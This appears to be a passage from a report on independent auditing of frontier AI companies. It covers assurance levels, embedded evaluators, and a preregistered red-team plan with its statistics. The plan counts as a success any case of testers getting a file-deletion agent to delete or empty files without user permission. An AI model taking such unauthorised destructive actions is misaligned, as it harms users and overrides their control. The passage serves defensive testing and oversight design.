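*Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026, proposes regular audits by outsiders with access to confidential information. The audits would cover the whole company, including its security and internal use of AI, not just one model. The proposal defines four increasing levels of assurance. At the first, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the fourth, they could rule out deception by the company on any significant matter. The proposal recommends the first level for leading AI systems in general and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at the third or fourth level.

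Outsiders can get more access through embedded assessments, in which evaluators work inside the company with access like that of employees who do similar work. METR's team at Anthropic has six people, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can still require the team to redact certain sensitive findings. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has promised similar access to independent evaluators.

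Charnock, Williams and colleagues recommend that embedded assessments run continuously and that evaluators publish detailed reports at least every three months. The company would have a narrow right to redact sensitive information but could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable. It would have to give a reason for refusing any request for access, and serious unresolved problems would go to its board. These terms would address several of the weaknesses above, but evaluators who share an office with the staff for a year may come to share their assumptions. Companies should therefore rotate evaluators or bring in a second organisation for some attacks.

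Anthropic has also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. The pledge does not guarantee adversarial testing, because an auditor might only check whether a company follows its own procedures. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, standards for outside assessments are at an early stage, and developers can strongly influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and what becomes public.

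### How to register an attack that nobody has planned yet

*Frontier AI Auditing* advises auditors to preregister their protocols, but also wants them to be free to choose their methods and change the scope as problems emerge. The two are compatible if the plan leaves the attacks open and fixes everything around them. For a new version of the file-deletion agent, an outside organisation might register this plan:

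| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | One frozen version, with its permission filter; the developer changes nothing during the test |
| Testers | 20 people whom the outside organisation selects at random from a list of qualified testers |
| Effort | 40 hours each, working separately, with no limit on attempts |
| Access | Everything an ordinary user has, plus the agent's logs and a description of the filter |
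| Attacks | Open; testers record every attempt |
| Success | The agent deletes or empties a file without the user's permission, as confirmed by two judges from outside the company |
| Other failures | Testers report them separately, even if no files are lost |
| Stopping rule | All testers use their full 40 hours, even after a success |
| Verdict | Fail if anyone succeeds; otherwise "no success in 800 hours under these conditions" |
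| Publication | The outside organisation publishes within 60 days; the developer may redact how an attack works, but not the number of successes, their severity or the effort |

The organisation can publish this plan on the first day, since it contains no attacks to leak. A public plan makes it hard for the developer to withhold the result, because readers will know that a report is due. It also stops the developer from ending the test early after the first success, and the testers from redefining success after a week without one.

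The 299-task formula should count testers here, not attempts, because each attempt builds on the last and 5,000 failed attempts are not 5,000 independent tests. If all 20 testers fail, the 95% upper bound on the share of similar testers who would succeed in 40 hours is 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or about 14%. Getting the bound below 1% would take 299 testers, all of whom fail. The formula also applies only if the testers work separately. A team that shares ideas will probably find more, but it counts as a single case. The plan could have the testers work alone for the first 20 hours and together for the rest, with the bound covering only the first 20 hours.

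A positive control would help readers interpret a clean result. The organisation could give some extra testers a copy of the agent with a planted weakness, without telling them about it. If only three out of ten found it, readers would know that any one tester could easily have missed a similar weakness in the real agent.

When outside testers find weaknesses, comparing their list with the developer's gives a rough estimate of how many remain undiscovered. Suppose the developer's staff found 12 weaknesses, and outsiders who had not seen that list found 10, including 6 of the same ones. The outsiders found half of the developer's 12, so if they were equally good at finding the others, their 10 would be half of all the weaknesses, for a total of 20. The two groups together found 16, which leaves about four. Ecologists use this method to estimate animal populations. Here the estimate is probably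 too low, because both groups will tend to find the easy weaknesses and miss the same hard ones.

If the agent fails, the developer will want to fix it and try again. Repeating the successful attacks would show only whether the fix blocks them. The second test needs its own registered plan and new hours of open-ended attack. It also needs the people who succeeded the first time, since they are the most likely to find a way around the fix.
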